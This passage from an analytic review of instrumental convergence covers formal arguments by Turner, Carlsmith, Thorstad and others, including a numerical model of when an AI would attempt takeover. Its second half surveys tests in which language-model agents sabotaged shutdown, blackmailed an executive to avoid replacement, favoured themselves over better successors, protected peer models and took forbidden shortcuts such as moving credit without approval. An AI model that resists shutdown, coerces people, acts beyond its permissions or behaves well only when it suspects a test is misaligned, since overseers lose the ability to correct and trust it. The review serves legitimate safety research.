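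Tarsney also considers that an agent might dislike seeking power in itself. This possibility would rule out absolute convergence, because nobody could be certain that the dislike was too weak to matter. He thinks the weak and strict versions would probably still hold, since someone who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it. But the odds that the agent would seek power could then be very close to even.

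Skewed distributions also affect the result, as in Turner's example of the glade and the oasis. Gallow's second condition excludes them, so in his model, when there are only two acts to choose from, each is always equally likely to be the rational choice.

His third condition, independence, is hard to reconcile with ordinary goals. An agent that wants paperclips gives similar values to worlds with similar numbers of paperclips, so how it values some worlds is good evidence of how it values others. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that desires are random, but he acknowledges that training an agent for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that predicting whether an agent with several goals will preserve itself also requires assumptions about how much weight each goal has.

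### Whether a rational agent must keep its goal

So far the agent has judged every ending by its current desires. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler challenge the idea that rationality requires the agent to keep those desires. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Arguments for convergence appeal only to means-rationality, because they are supposed to apply to agents with any goal.

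Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She works towards the goal by painting all day, but doesn't press the button. On the second day she stops painting, but she no longer has the goal, so means-rationality doesn't require her to paint. Southan and his co-authors conclude that she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has.

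A common way of stating the requirement, which philosophers call the wide-scope reading, leaves room for this conclusion. Someone who intends to catch an early train, and believes that this requires setting an alarm, is incoherent if she doesn't intend to set one. On the wide-scope reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, she can escape the incoherence by intending the means, dropping the end, or giving up the belief that the means is necessary. One objection to this reading is that giving up the belief seems less rational than the other two, but dropping the end does satisfy the requirement.

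The most natural objection is that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she keeps that goal, yet she lets the goal go. Southan and his co-authors call this the delay objection. They agree that it would normally be irrational to give up the means to one's end in advance, as Marian would if she threw away her paint. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because losing a goal never causes an agent to fail at a goal it still has.

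One critic replied on LessWrong that means-rationality is about taking the necessary means to a goal, and that an agent can violate it before any failure occurs. Throwing away the paint is irrational when Marian does it, even though the wall isn't due to be finished until the next day. If it's irrational because it gives up a necessary means, the same reason applies to letting go of the goal, and the exception needs a further argument. Southan answered that an agent can look ahead using its present goal and still regard failure as irrelevant in a future where it no longer has that goal.

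Other critics said this describes an unusual kind of agent. Suppose an agent can make ten paperclips a day for two days, or make ten paperclips on the first day, then change its goal and make ten cakes on the second. If it judges both days by its present goal, it counts 20 successes for keeping the goal and 10 for changing it, so it keeps the goal. An agent that judges each day by the goal it has that day counts 20 either way and has no reason to prefer keeping its goal. One commenter noted that this second kind of agent would change its goal to something very easy if it could.

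Southan replied that the argument doesn't depend on any particular utility function and doesn't predict that agents will abandon their goals. He accepted that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually instrumentally rational. He claims only that abandoning it isn't irrational. He also found it plausible that developers will build AI systems that judge the future by their present goals, as people often do. Such systems would protect their goals, but partly because of how people built them, and no one could have predicted this just from knowing that the systems were rational.

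The forum exchange doesn't settle what rationality requires, and no journal appears to have published a reply. Gallow's result holds for agents that maximise expected utility by their present desires, because they evaluate giving up a goal like any other act, and it usually has worse expected results. Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion about almost any intelligent agent, so they also need a reason to expect agents to evaluate the future this way.

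## When convergent subgoals lead to disaster

An agent can protect its goal, keep its options open and gather resources without harming anyone. But in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, Turner conjectured that unaligned goals tend to have optimal policies that cause catastrophe, because those goals give the agent an incentive to seek power. The conjecture applies to agents acting in the real world, or in a similarly complex environment with other agents, so a perfect noughts-and-crosses player is not a counterexample.

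Turner counts a goal as aligned if every policy that remains optimal for it as the agent becomes ever more farsighted does what people want. This test depends only on the effects of the agent's behaviour, not on its intentions.

### Two kinds of catastrophe

Turner defines catastrophe in terms of attainable utility, which is how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its current situation. An event is a catastrophe for you if it destroys your ability to get what you want. Suppose you have built a settlement, and someone seizes it, fortifies it and hires guards to keep you out. The new owner can still farm the land, but you can do almost nothing with it unless the owner chooses to help.

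Almost any event is a catastrophe for some conceivable goal. If an agent values only universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe, the first tied shoe is a catastrophe for it. Turner distinguishes such value-specific catastrophes from objective ones, which destroy the prospects of many agents with different goals. An asteroid strike is objective because afterwards hardly anyone can survive, build things or help other people. An event can destroy agents' prospects even if those agents don't exist. For example, breaking a fish tank makes it impossible for a fish to live there, even if the tank held no fish.

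He argues that most catastrophes for humanity are objective. He accepts that human values are complicated, so a mind with nearly all of them might still create a terrible future if it lacked, say, our dislike of endless repetition. But he thinks people's ability to build a good future is much less fragile. Given energy, resources and time, they can recover from most setbacks, partly because a bad event in one place doesn't stop them from improving things elsewhere.

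One reader objected that this definition hides the fact that some catastrophes are worse than others. An asteroid would at least end all torture, whereas an AI that wanted people to suffer could do far worse. If someone were about to release such an AI, it might be better to release a paperclip maximiser first, even though that would make a catastrophe certain. Turner agreed, but he wanted a name for the whole class, just as people call many outcomes good without claiming that each is the best possible.

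### What the conjecture rests on

Turner derives the conjecture from two claims:

- If people still have control over the future, their long-term prospects are still reasonably good.
- Realistically, agents have an incentive to take control from people only to gain power for their own goals.

The claim about people's prospects concerns what they could achieve. They might keep control and waste it.

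Together, the two claims explain why an agent that deliberately caused a catastrophe would probably do so by seeking power. If people's prospects have collapsed, they must have lost control, and an agent that took control from them did so for its own goal. But we can't tell from the claims how often this would happen. Even if an agent would take control only to serve its own goal, most goals might not give it enough reason to do so. To conclude that unaligned goals "tend to" have catastrophic optimal policies, we also need to know that taking control from people is the best policy for most unaligned goals.

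Turner admits several exceptions. If the best way to pursue a goal is to do nothing, the goal may be unaligned but harmless. If an agent values hurting people for its own sake, its best policy is catastrophic, but power-seeking isn't the reason. An AI might also cause a disaster by accident, for example by mismanaging a power grid and so triggering a nuclear war. He also considers only a single capable AI, not the wider effects of many people deploying such systems.

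### Why agents come into conflict

Turner imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, with identical reward functions that reward each agent for gaining power. They can still be rivals, just as two people who love coffee may compete for the last cup because each wants to drink it. Ogre could achieve more of its possible goals if Giant were not using the same resources, and vice versa, so each has a reason to push the other aside. Most agents want power only as a means, but Turner expects the same competition among them.

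A simple model shows what this depends on. Several rooms each hold one agent permanently, and an agent's reward for a room is a random number between 0 and 1, as in the candy example. One agent chooses its room after another has taken the room it likes best. The table gives the average reward of the agent that chooses second:

| Number of rooms | If it were alone | If the other has unrelated tastes | If the other has the same tastes |
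|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.980 |

When two agents pick from three rooms, choosing first is valuable even if their tastes are unrelated, and more valuable if both want the same room. Choosing first hardly matters when there are a hundred rooms. So whether power-seeking leads to conflict depends on scarcity, as it did for the players who shared ore. Jacob Stavrianos, who worked on the problem under Turner's mentorship, noted that it had been unclear how to formalise the intuition that sufficiently advanced agents will fight over resources.

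### Measuring the conflict

In their multi-agent work at Gladstone AI, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo studied this conflict in small grid worlds, with one agent representing a human and the other a powerful AI. They gave the human a random reward function, trained it without the AI, and froze its policy. Then they trained the AI to do as well as possible against that fixed policy. They chose this order because they assumed an AI would learn so much faster than people that people would seem to stand still. They repeated the process for many pairs of reward functions and calculated each agent's POWER at every combination of positions.

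A human and an AI on a nine-cell grid can occupy 81 combinations of positions. When both agents had the same reward function, they also had the same POWER in every combination, and the human did better when the AI stood in the centre, where it had the most options. When their reward functions were unrelated, having more options made the AI less useful to the human, who did best in the centre with the AI in a corner.

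Harris and Suo found the same pattern in a maze with 31 cells and 961 combinations of the two agents' positions. When the agents were short-sighted, the human's POWER was highest when it was at a junction and the AI was at a dead end. Across all the combinations, the two agents' POWER was negatively correlated, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. They called their results direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis.

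Part of this conflict comes from how rewards were assigned. The agents could stand in the same cell, so neither could block the other. But each reward depended on both agents' positions, and whenever the AI moved, the human faced a completely new set of rewards. The human therefore cared as much about the AI's position as about its own. If each agent had cared only about its own cell, the AI's position would have made no difference to the human's POWER, and the correlation would have been zero.

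Harris and Suo then banned the agents from sharing a cell, which let one physically obstruct the other. The effect depended on how farsighted the agents were:

- For short-sighted agents, the ban reduced the conflict. Both had less POWER when they were next to each other, so both benefited from keeping apart. The correlation was still negative.
- For farsighted agents, the ban made the conflict worse. The AI had the most POWER when it was two steps from trapping the human in a dead-end corridor.

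The corridor result is more informative because it shows how one agent gains at the other's expense. Harris and Suo were surprised that this advantage appeared quite abruptly as they made the agents more farsighted. They called their evidence anecdotal and far short of a systematic study. The human in the model also never adapts to the AI, so the results apply best where people can no longer respond.

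### When seizing control would be rational

A conflict of interest gives an agent a reason to seek power, and other reasons may outweigh it. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out what it would take for an AI to seek power in ways that its developers did not intend. He admits that he left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. His conditions fall into three groups:

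- Planning: the AI can make plans and choose between them, and such planning actually drives its behaviour. It is consistent enough to carry out its plans, and it considers plans that involve seizing power.
- Motives: the AI cares at least partly about outcomes in the world. It also cares about a long enough period to gain power and then use it. Extra computing power is no help with a coding task due in ten minutes if stealing it takes an hour.
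- Incentives: all things considered, the AI prefers its best plan for seizing power to its best alternative.

Carlsmith expects AI systems to meet the conditions on planning and motives, or something close to them, by default. Companies want AI systems that can run experiments or manage businesses, which requires planning for real outcomes. He is less sure about the time horizon, since many useful tasks are short. But someone might ask an AI to help a company grow over five years, or training might accidentally produce a concern for the distant future.

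The condition on incentives is harder to assess. Carlsmith compares an AI with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. Knowing that $10 million is useful is little help in predicting whether she will steal it, because her decision also depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

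### One comparison, with numbers

The same reasoning applies to an AI that can go on cooperating with people or try to seize control. Suppose it values cooperation at C, successful control at S and failure at F. Let k be the cost, by its own standards, of the deception or harm involved, which it pays whether or not it succeeds. If p is its chance of success, it should make the attempt only if

pS + (1 − p)F − k > C.

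This means that p must be above (C − F + k)/(S − F). Take C = 60, S = 100, F = 0 and k = 10. At even odds, the attempt is worth 50 − 10 = 40, so the AI does better to cooperate. It would need more than a 70 per cent chance of success to change its mind. Altering one number at a time changes this threshold:

| What changes | New value | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 70% |
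| The AI has no scruples about the means | k = 0 | 60% |
| Failure costs it less | F = 40 | 50% |
| Cooperation gets it little of what it wants | C = 10 | 20% |
| A takeover damages much of what it wants | S = 75 | 93% |

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure them for a real system. But they illustrate how people can change the outcome by altering what the AI wants or what it can do, without giving it a perfect goal. Carlsmith calls these two approaches motivation control and option control. Societies similarly prevent crime both by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by making theft difficult.

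Now suppose takeover is easy. The AI has a 99 per cent chance of success and so many methods available that it can find one that doesn't violate its scruples. The attempt is worth 99, so the AI will cooperate only if cooperation is worth at least that much. Its fear of failure hardly matters, and even a slight preference for having control can be enough to make it attempt takeover. Carlsmith argues that much of the classic literature assumes this situation, in which one superintelligent system has an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* similarly found convergence most predictive when agents could gain nearly absolute power.

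Carlsmith thinks the first superintelligent system might well have such an advantage if AI progress is very fast, but he doesn't consider this inevitable. Slightly weaker AI systems would already exist and could help guard against it, though they might cooperate with the system they are guarding or independently stop obeying people. He therefore expects that people will probably come to depend on powerful AI systems not seeking control, on restrictions that work, or on both.

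The comparison also leaves out time. An AI with a 10 per cent chance of success today might expect a 90 per cent chance in two years. Cooperating now preserves that opportunity, as it does for Bostrom's pi-calculating machine. An AI can also misjudge its chances, and try and fail.

### Thorstad's objection to the informal argument

Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish that AI systems will seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad's 2026 paper examines an informal argument whose premises are that people will soon deploy misaligned agents and that such agents would seek power to a disastrous degree.

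He replies that misalignment can be trivial, as with an AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea. The argument requires values so distorted that the AI would care far too little about human disempowerment, or that some other goal could outweigh this concern.

A small error in an AI's values can become large, however, if the mistaken value keeps adding up. Suppose an AI values people's continued control at 1,000 points and, by mistake, each extra cup of green tea at 0.001 points. If seizing control would lead to a billion extra cups, they would be worth a million points, far more than people's control. If the total value of tea could never exceed 100 points, it would never outweigh people's control. The size of the initial error therefore matters less than whether the mistaken value levels off and how much the AI could achieve.

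Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems would make the crude mistakes found in simple ones. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours for research if it were a superintelligence told only to cure cancer quickly, it said it wouldn't and explained why. This is good evidence that a language model can understand the spirit of an instruction, but much weaker evidence of how a system would act when it had real tools and something to gain.

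### His challenges to the theorems

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raised five challenges to results such as Turner's. The 2026 paper keeps two of them and adds another, that we can learn little about a real agent from rearranged goals.

Thorstad calls one challenge "premise shifting". Turner's theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but an agent that resists shutdown isn't necessarily trying to disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown mainly explains why people couldn't easily stop an agent that was already trying to do so. An agent might also gain power, in Turner's sense, to be better placed to save whales.

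The missing step could be that if people can switch an agent off, its surest way to stay on may be to take that ability away from them. The corridor in Harris and Suo's maze shows how protecting one's own options can mean restricting someone else's. But an agent might have easier ways to protect itself, such as making copies or being useful enough that people keep it running. The challenge is therefore right that the theorems don't prove disaster, but they still support one step in a longer argument for it.

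Thorstad argues that the models describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to consider the reasons against doing so, which he calls the wise fool problem. He notes that psychologists don't think simple reinforcement learning can explain all human thought, so it seems a poor model of a superintelligence. He adds that Turner and Tadepalli's speculation about advanced training goes well beyond what they proved.

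But an MDP can describe what an agent is able to bring about without describing how it reasons, however sophisticated that reasoning is. If careful moral reflection leads an agent to rank the possible outcomes, the theorems apply to that ranking too. Reflection may make some rankings much more likely than others, though, and we can't tell which from the theorems.

The models also leave out designers' intentions, an omission Thorstad calls designer neutrality. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Bit Universe, for example, someone has to decide how much the agent values the region where people live. Thorstad suggests that designers would set this value high, so that resources would flow towards people.

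This fix fails in the Bit Universe because an agent that values the inhabited region highly still rebuilds it to suit itself. Designers need the agent to care about what the people want, which is much harder to specify than how much a region matters. Thorstad is still right that the claim of difficulty needs its own argument, since the theorems don't show how well designers will do.

The challenge added in 2026 is that rearranged goals are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on its own values, even if most rearrangements of them would favour something else. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it isn't just luck that he has his actual values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of criminal rearrangements without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

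The count is more useful to an observer who doesn't know what an agent values. Krakovna and Kramar applied it only to states that training left undetermined, where we may have little other evidence. We should rely on it less as we learn more about how an agent developed. Thorstad's upbringing is strong evidence of how he treats old ladies, and good training might be equally strong evidence of how an AI behaves in familiar situations.

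Thorstad then asks whether the threat has an easy fix. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has 90 states and the rest of the model has 10, a farsighted agent with random rewards will enter Dreamland nine times in ten. Either this solves the problem, or it fails because a sophisticated agent would realise that Dreamland's states are all much the same. If it fails for that reason, Thorstad says, we can no longer rely on counting states to predict that agents will avoid shutdown.

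The counting argument can still work if we count only differences that matter to the agent's goal. For an agent that cares about towers in the outside world, all 90 rooms in Dreamland may lead to the same result, so they count as one outcome. If the other ten rooms lead to different results and each of the 11 outcomes is equally likely to be best, the agent stays out of Dreamland ten times in eleven. This reply depends on an assumption about what agents care about, which supports Thorstad's broader point that strong conclusions need substantive assumptions.

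Thorstad also proposes two simple safeguards. In the first, an agent estimates the probability q that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, then multiplies the act's value by q or q². Suppose a safe act has a value of 50 and q = 0.99, and a drastic act has a value of 1,000 and q = 0.1. The drastic act scores higher when multiplied by q, at 100 to 49.5. The safe act scores higher when multiplied by q², at 49 to 10, but not if the drastic act's value is 10,000. In the second safeguard, the agent ignores any act with q below some threshold, so a high value can't make up for a q that is too low. This works only if the estimates remain accurate for the unusual plans that a capable agent might find.

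The last challenge, amorality, is that the theorems assume agents with little moral understanding or motivation. Thorstad points out that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgments. He accepts that AI systems, like people, may be morally imperfect, but says someone must show why they would be bad enough to disempower humanity.

A system can understand morality without caring about it. If it has other goals, it could use its knowledge of what people consider wrong to avoid suspicion. The disagreement is therefore about which motivations training produces. Moral motivation also has to be strong and broad enough for the choices the system will face. Scruples that keep a system from committing a risky crime may not keep it from taking over if takeover is easy and the scruples don't cover the method.

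### What would have to hold together

Convergent subgoals would lead to disaster in the way Turner describes only if all of the following were true. The conditions are correlated, because a more capable AI is more likely to succeed, has more ways around its scruples and is less constrained by people's defences. Multiplying separate probability estimates as if the conditions were independent could therefore understate the overall risk.

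1. People build an AI that plans, carries out its plans and considers gaining power over them.
2. It cares about outcomes in the world over a long enough period to gain that power and use it.
3. Its goals conflict with people keeping control, because they hold something it needs or would interfere with its plans.
4. It expects to do better by seizing control than by cooperating, after allowing for its scruples and the risk of failure.
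5. It can succeed, either alone or because other AI systems help it or seek power at the same time.
6. People's safeguards fail to stop it.
7. People lose control permanently, and whatever controls the future afterwards doesn't give them what they want.

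## Tests and incidents with language models

Language models can now run commands on a computer, read a company's email and work through a long task on their own. Researchers call such a model an agent. Several groups have tested whether agents resist shutdown or take resources that nobody gave them, and in some tests most of the agents did. But an agent can do these things for reasons unrelated to instrumental convergence, such as a confusing instruction.

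### What a test has to show

Suppose an agent blocks its own shutdown while it is translating a manual. This counts as good evidence of instrumental convergence only if the experiment also shows four things:

1. The agent pursues the same subgoal when its assigned goal is different, for example when it is sorting receipts or monitoring a greenhouse.
2. It pursues the subgoal as a means. If staying on no longer helps with the task, the resistance should stop.
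3. It isn't imitating. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who fear death and fictional machines that refuse to be switched off.
4. Its instructions are clear. Otherwise it may resist because it thinks its user wants the job finished.

The second condition is easy to test. Researchers can schedule the shutdown before the end of the job in half of the runs and after it in the other half. An agent that resists in order to finish the job will do so only when the shutdown would interrupt it, while an agent that imitates robots in films, or that values survival for its own sake, may well resist in both cases.

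Unclear instructions can make a model appear to be protecting itself. Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, repeated an experiment in which a model reads that if it scores above 50 per cent on an arithmetic test, developers will not deploy it and will remove some of its abilities. DeepSeek's R1 scored 50 per cent or lower in about 60 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's o3 did so in about 32 per cent. The prompt also included a statement that the researchers wanted to find out whether the model could be deployed, and R1 often concluded that its instructions were to score low. When Kroiz and Singh made the intention clearer, the rates fell to 4.2 per cent for R1, close to its ordinary error rate, and to zero for o3.

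*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, treats an agent's behaviour as the starting point for investigating its motives. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that researchers find such behaviour by searching for it, so its frequency in ordinary use remains unclear.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, ran the best-known shutdown test. An agent solved a series of maths problems and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the agent down. Palisade counted the agent as resisting if it kept answering problems anyway.

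*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026), a review of this research, reports that in the first trials o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when instructed to allow it. Palisade later tested 13 models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction took priority "over literally any other". Chin gives a rate of about 90 per cent for Grok 4 under a strong instruction. The difference may arise because Palisade tried the instructions both in the user's message and in the system prompt, the text that sets up the model beforehand.

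Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test to find out why models resisted. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of these conditions:

| What the model knew | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown would come mid-task | 7% |
| The same, and the user had said to allow it | 84% |
| The same, and allowing it took priority over every other instruction | 100% |
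| The same, and the model would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown would come after the task, with no instruction about priority | 100% |

The team counted any action other than immediately asking for the next problem as a failure, even if the model only looked at a file first. This strict measure helps to explain the 7 per cent, since Gemini models nearly always allowed the shutdown by Palisade's measure. With the clearest instructions, o3 and the smaller o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. A perfect record over 1,000 runs makes a failure rate above about 0.3 per cent unlikely under the same conditions, but it doesn't prove that a model will always comply.

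Gemini's written reasoning also suggested confusion. In a third of the runs where it had no advance instruction to allow shutdown and failed to comply, it wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. It failed less often when the user had told it in advance to allow shutdown, but it raised the same suspicion in 89 per cent of those failures. The DeepMind team concluded that the models didn't know which instruction took priority, and that the test gave little evidence of a drive to survive.

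A Palisade researcher replied that the two groups mostly agreed. Palisade had never claimed to find a drive to survive, and he too attributed the resistance to something like a drive to complete tasks. He disputed the claim that clear wording removes the problem, because the same wording had not eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tested. He also said his team had found the behaviour in roughly the second set-up it tried, which makes it less likely to have come from a long search. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* nevertheless concedes that behavioural research mostly produces "existence proofs", which show that a model can act in a certain way but don't explain when or why it does.

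The remaining dispute is about whether a drive to complete tasks would be reassuring. On one view, it would be. If a model resists shutdown only because of the goal in its prompt, developers can add a rule that shutdown comes first, and better models should understand such rules better. On the other view, this is how instrumental convergence is supposed to work. An agent needs no lasting wish to survive if it works out, for each new task, that shutdown would get in the way. A rule about shutdown would then address only one subgoal, and developers would have to anticipate all the others.

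The last row of the table supports the second view more than the DeepMind team's conclusion might suggest. With the original instructions, Gemini complied at once in 7 per cent of runs where shutdown would interrupt its task and in every run where the task was already finished. An agent that resists shutdown as a means to finishing its task would behave this way, but so would one that misunderstands its user's priorities, because the conflict between the instructions disappears once the task is over. Since every run used the same kind of task, the experiment also can't show that agents with different goals would resist.

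Training may also have given models a habit of getting around obstacles. Chin reports Palisade's suggestion that reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems, which mainly rewards correct final answers, might have this effect. This would fit Turner's argument that reward strengthens whatever computations preceded it. An agent with this habit could resist shutdown without working out that staying on is useful.

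In February 2026, Palisade Research also reported shutdown resistance in a physical robot controlled by a language model. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

### Models that face replacement

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* gave 16 models from several companies ordinary business tasks and access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Instructing the models not to blackmail anyone or leak information made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it. Chin notes that the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the models to achieve their goals, and that they knew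 of no such behaviour in real use.

In some versions of the study, the company's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal, so a replacement would have worked against that goal. In another version, the researchers gave the model no explicit goal and described a replacement that would keep the same priorities and perform better. Most models still resorted to blackmail in that version.

This result fits instrumental convergence poorly, though it is often taken as a sign of a strong drive to survive. An agent that wants to survive only for the sake of its goal should accept replacement by a successor that would do the same work better. For example, if a model could do 80 units of useful work and its successor could do 90, a model that cared only about the work would let itself be replaced.

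Distrust could change the model's decision. If a falsely described successor would do no useful work, the model should accept replacement only if it thought the company's description at least 89 per cent likely to be true, since 0.89 × 90 is about 80. Some models said that they couldn't verify the successor's priorities. Others asserted that self-preservation was critical, or reasoned that shutting them down must be bad because of their past service. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up. The experiment can't separate these causes, and any of them could result from imitation.

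Later training results also suggest that stories about AI affect how models behave. Chin describes a May 2026 follow-up in which Anthropic trained Claude on examples of safety principles and fiction about well-behaved AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and more recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. This suggests that stories about badly behaved AI may have contributed to the blackmail, though the training included more than fiction. Chin argues that the same motive will reappear in other forms and points to new problems in later tests, such as secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. But helping with fraud doesn't protect the model or its goal, so these cases are weak evidence of a shared motive.

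Low blackmail rates are also hard to interpret. In Anthropic's tests, Claude blackmailed people much more often when it treated the scenario as real in its reasoning than when it treated it as a test. A model that has learned to recognise this scenario as a test might behave well in it and differently elsewhere.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models judge a software upgrade. Each model saw the test scores of two AI systems, one in use and one that might replace it. The replacement always had the higher average score, by up to 5 percentage points. Each model judged 1,000 scenarios twice, first in the role of the system in use and then in the role of the replacement. Its self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which it recommended keeping the old system when playing the old system and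 switching when playing the new one.

A consistent judge would score zero, and a model that answered at random would score 25 per cent. Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40 per cent. GPT-5.2 scored 61.3 per cent and a version of Grok 4 scored 77.7 per cent. Models in the role of the old system often invented reasons for keeping it, such as the cost of integrating a new one, then dismissed these costs when they played the new system. Contradictions were most common when the two systems had similar scores.

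Caution about upgrades can't explain these contradictions, because a cautious judge would recommend the same thing in both roles. Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to judge as outsiders. Their answers as outsiders mostly agreed with their answers as candidates but often disagreed with their answers as the old system, so the contradictions came mainly from the old system's role.

Even so, the experiment provides little evidence about instrumental convergence, because the models had no task that depended on their staying in use. A model might defend the system it has been told it is, as a salesperson defends a product. In one example, a model acknowledged in its reasoning that the new system was better on all four measures, then listed points to raise for keeping the old one.

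Extra reasoning made the contradictions less common, which also suggests role-play. The rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8 per cent with little reasoning to 37.9 per cent with a lot, and the rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 85.6 to 41.6 per cent when the researchers switched reasoning on. If models resisted replacement because they had worked out that survival was useful, more reasoning should have made resistance more common. The rate might instead have fallen because models that reason more are better at noticing a test, but when the researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with noticing one, the rate didn't rise in either of the two models they tried.

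The results of other variations fit more than one explanation. When the prompt described the successor as a fine-tuned version of the current model, the rate fell by 8.7 percentage points in one version of Qwen3-30B and by 16.5 in another. An agent protecting its goal would have less reason to resist a successor likely to share it, but a model imitating loyalty to its own kind would also resist less. An explicit instruction to accept replacement reduced the two rates to 32.1 and 3.2 per cent.

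Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5 per cent, but good judgement doesn't fully explain this result. In about a quarter of the scenarios, it recommended the other system in both roles. When the researchers used real models' names and scores, it agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores. The test can't distinguish a model that weighs the evidence from one that defers to every challenger.

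Models may also protect each other. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to keep another model from being shut down. Saving a peer does not usually help a model with its assigned task, so a purely instrumental explanation is less plausible here. The researchers suggested that the models might be following patterns in human data, where people protect loved ones and even strangers, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents.

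### When a shortcut helps with the job

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, came closer to testing whether agents pursue such subgoals as a means to an end. They gave ten models seven office tasks, such as preventing a cloud service from running out of credit or finishing an analysis before a machine's scheduled shutdown. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, for example moving credit from another team without approval. No prompt mentioned the shortcut, so agents had to discover it from the files and tools they were given.

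The researchers ran every task in eight versions, three times per model. That makes 210 runs of each version and 1,680 in all. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of these, or 5.1 per cent. The study reports some results as differences between versions, from which the other counts follow:

| Version | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
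| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical and existential stakes | 3 |
| Vague rules about the shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

The most important comparison is between the two versions that permit the shortcut, where agents took it 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't. Neither version involves disobedience, and the prompts differ only in whether the shortcut is useful, so this is good evidence that usefulness causes some of the behaviour.

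Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect. This fits Carlsmith's account of incentives, in which an agent has more reason to break the rules when following them achieves less. In one task, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short, took them from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 had the same shortage, reported it and left the task unfinished. In most runs with a blocked procedure, the agent took no shortcut. Telling agents that success was critical made no measurable difference.

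Confusion explains less of the behavior here than in the shutdown tests. A separate review confirmed that the agent had used the shortcut for its task in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of those it had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or a document that stated the limits, though opening a document doesn't prove that the agent understood it. When the researchers repeated the blocked version with two Gemini models, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, and a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4. Agents openly suspected a test in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, though others may have suspected one without saying so.

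The behaviour was also concentrated in a few models and tasks. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, and each took shortcuts in about 17 per cent of its runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the cases. Some shortcuts, such as overriding a maintenance pause, are not usually listed as convergent subgoals.

The study also does not test convergence across goals, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge. Each task has its own shortcut, so the goal and the subgoal change together. A direct test would offer agents the same shortcut, such as postponing a shutdown, in all seven tasks.

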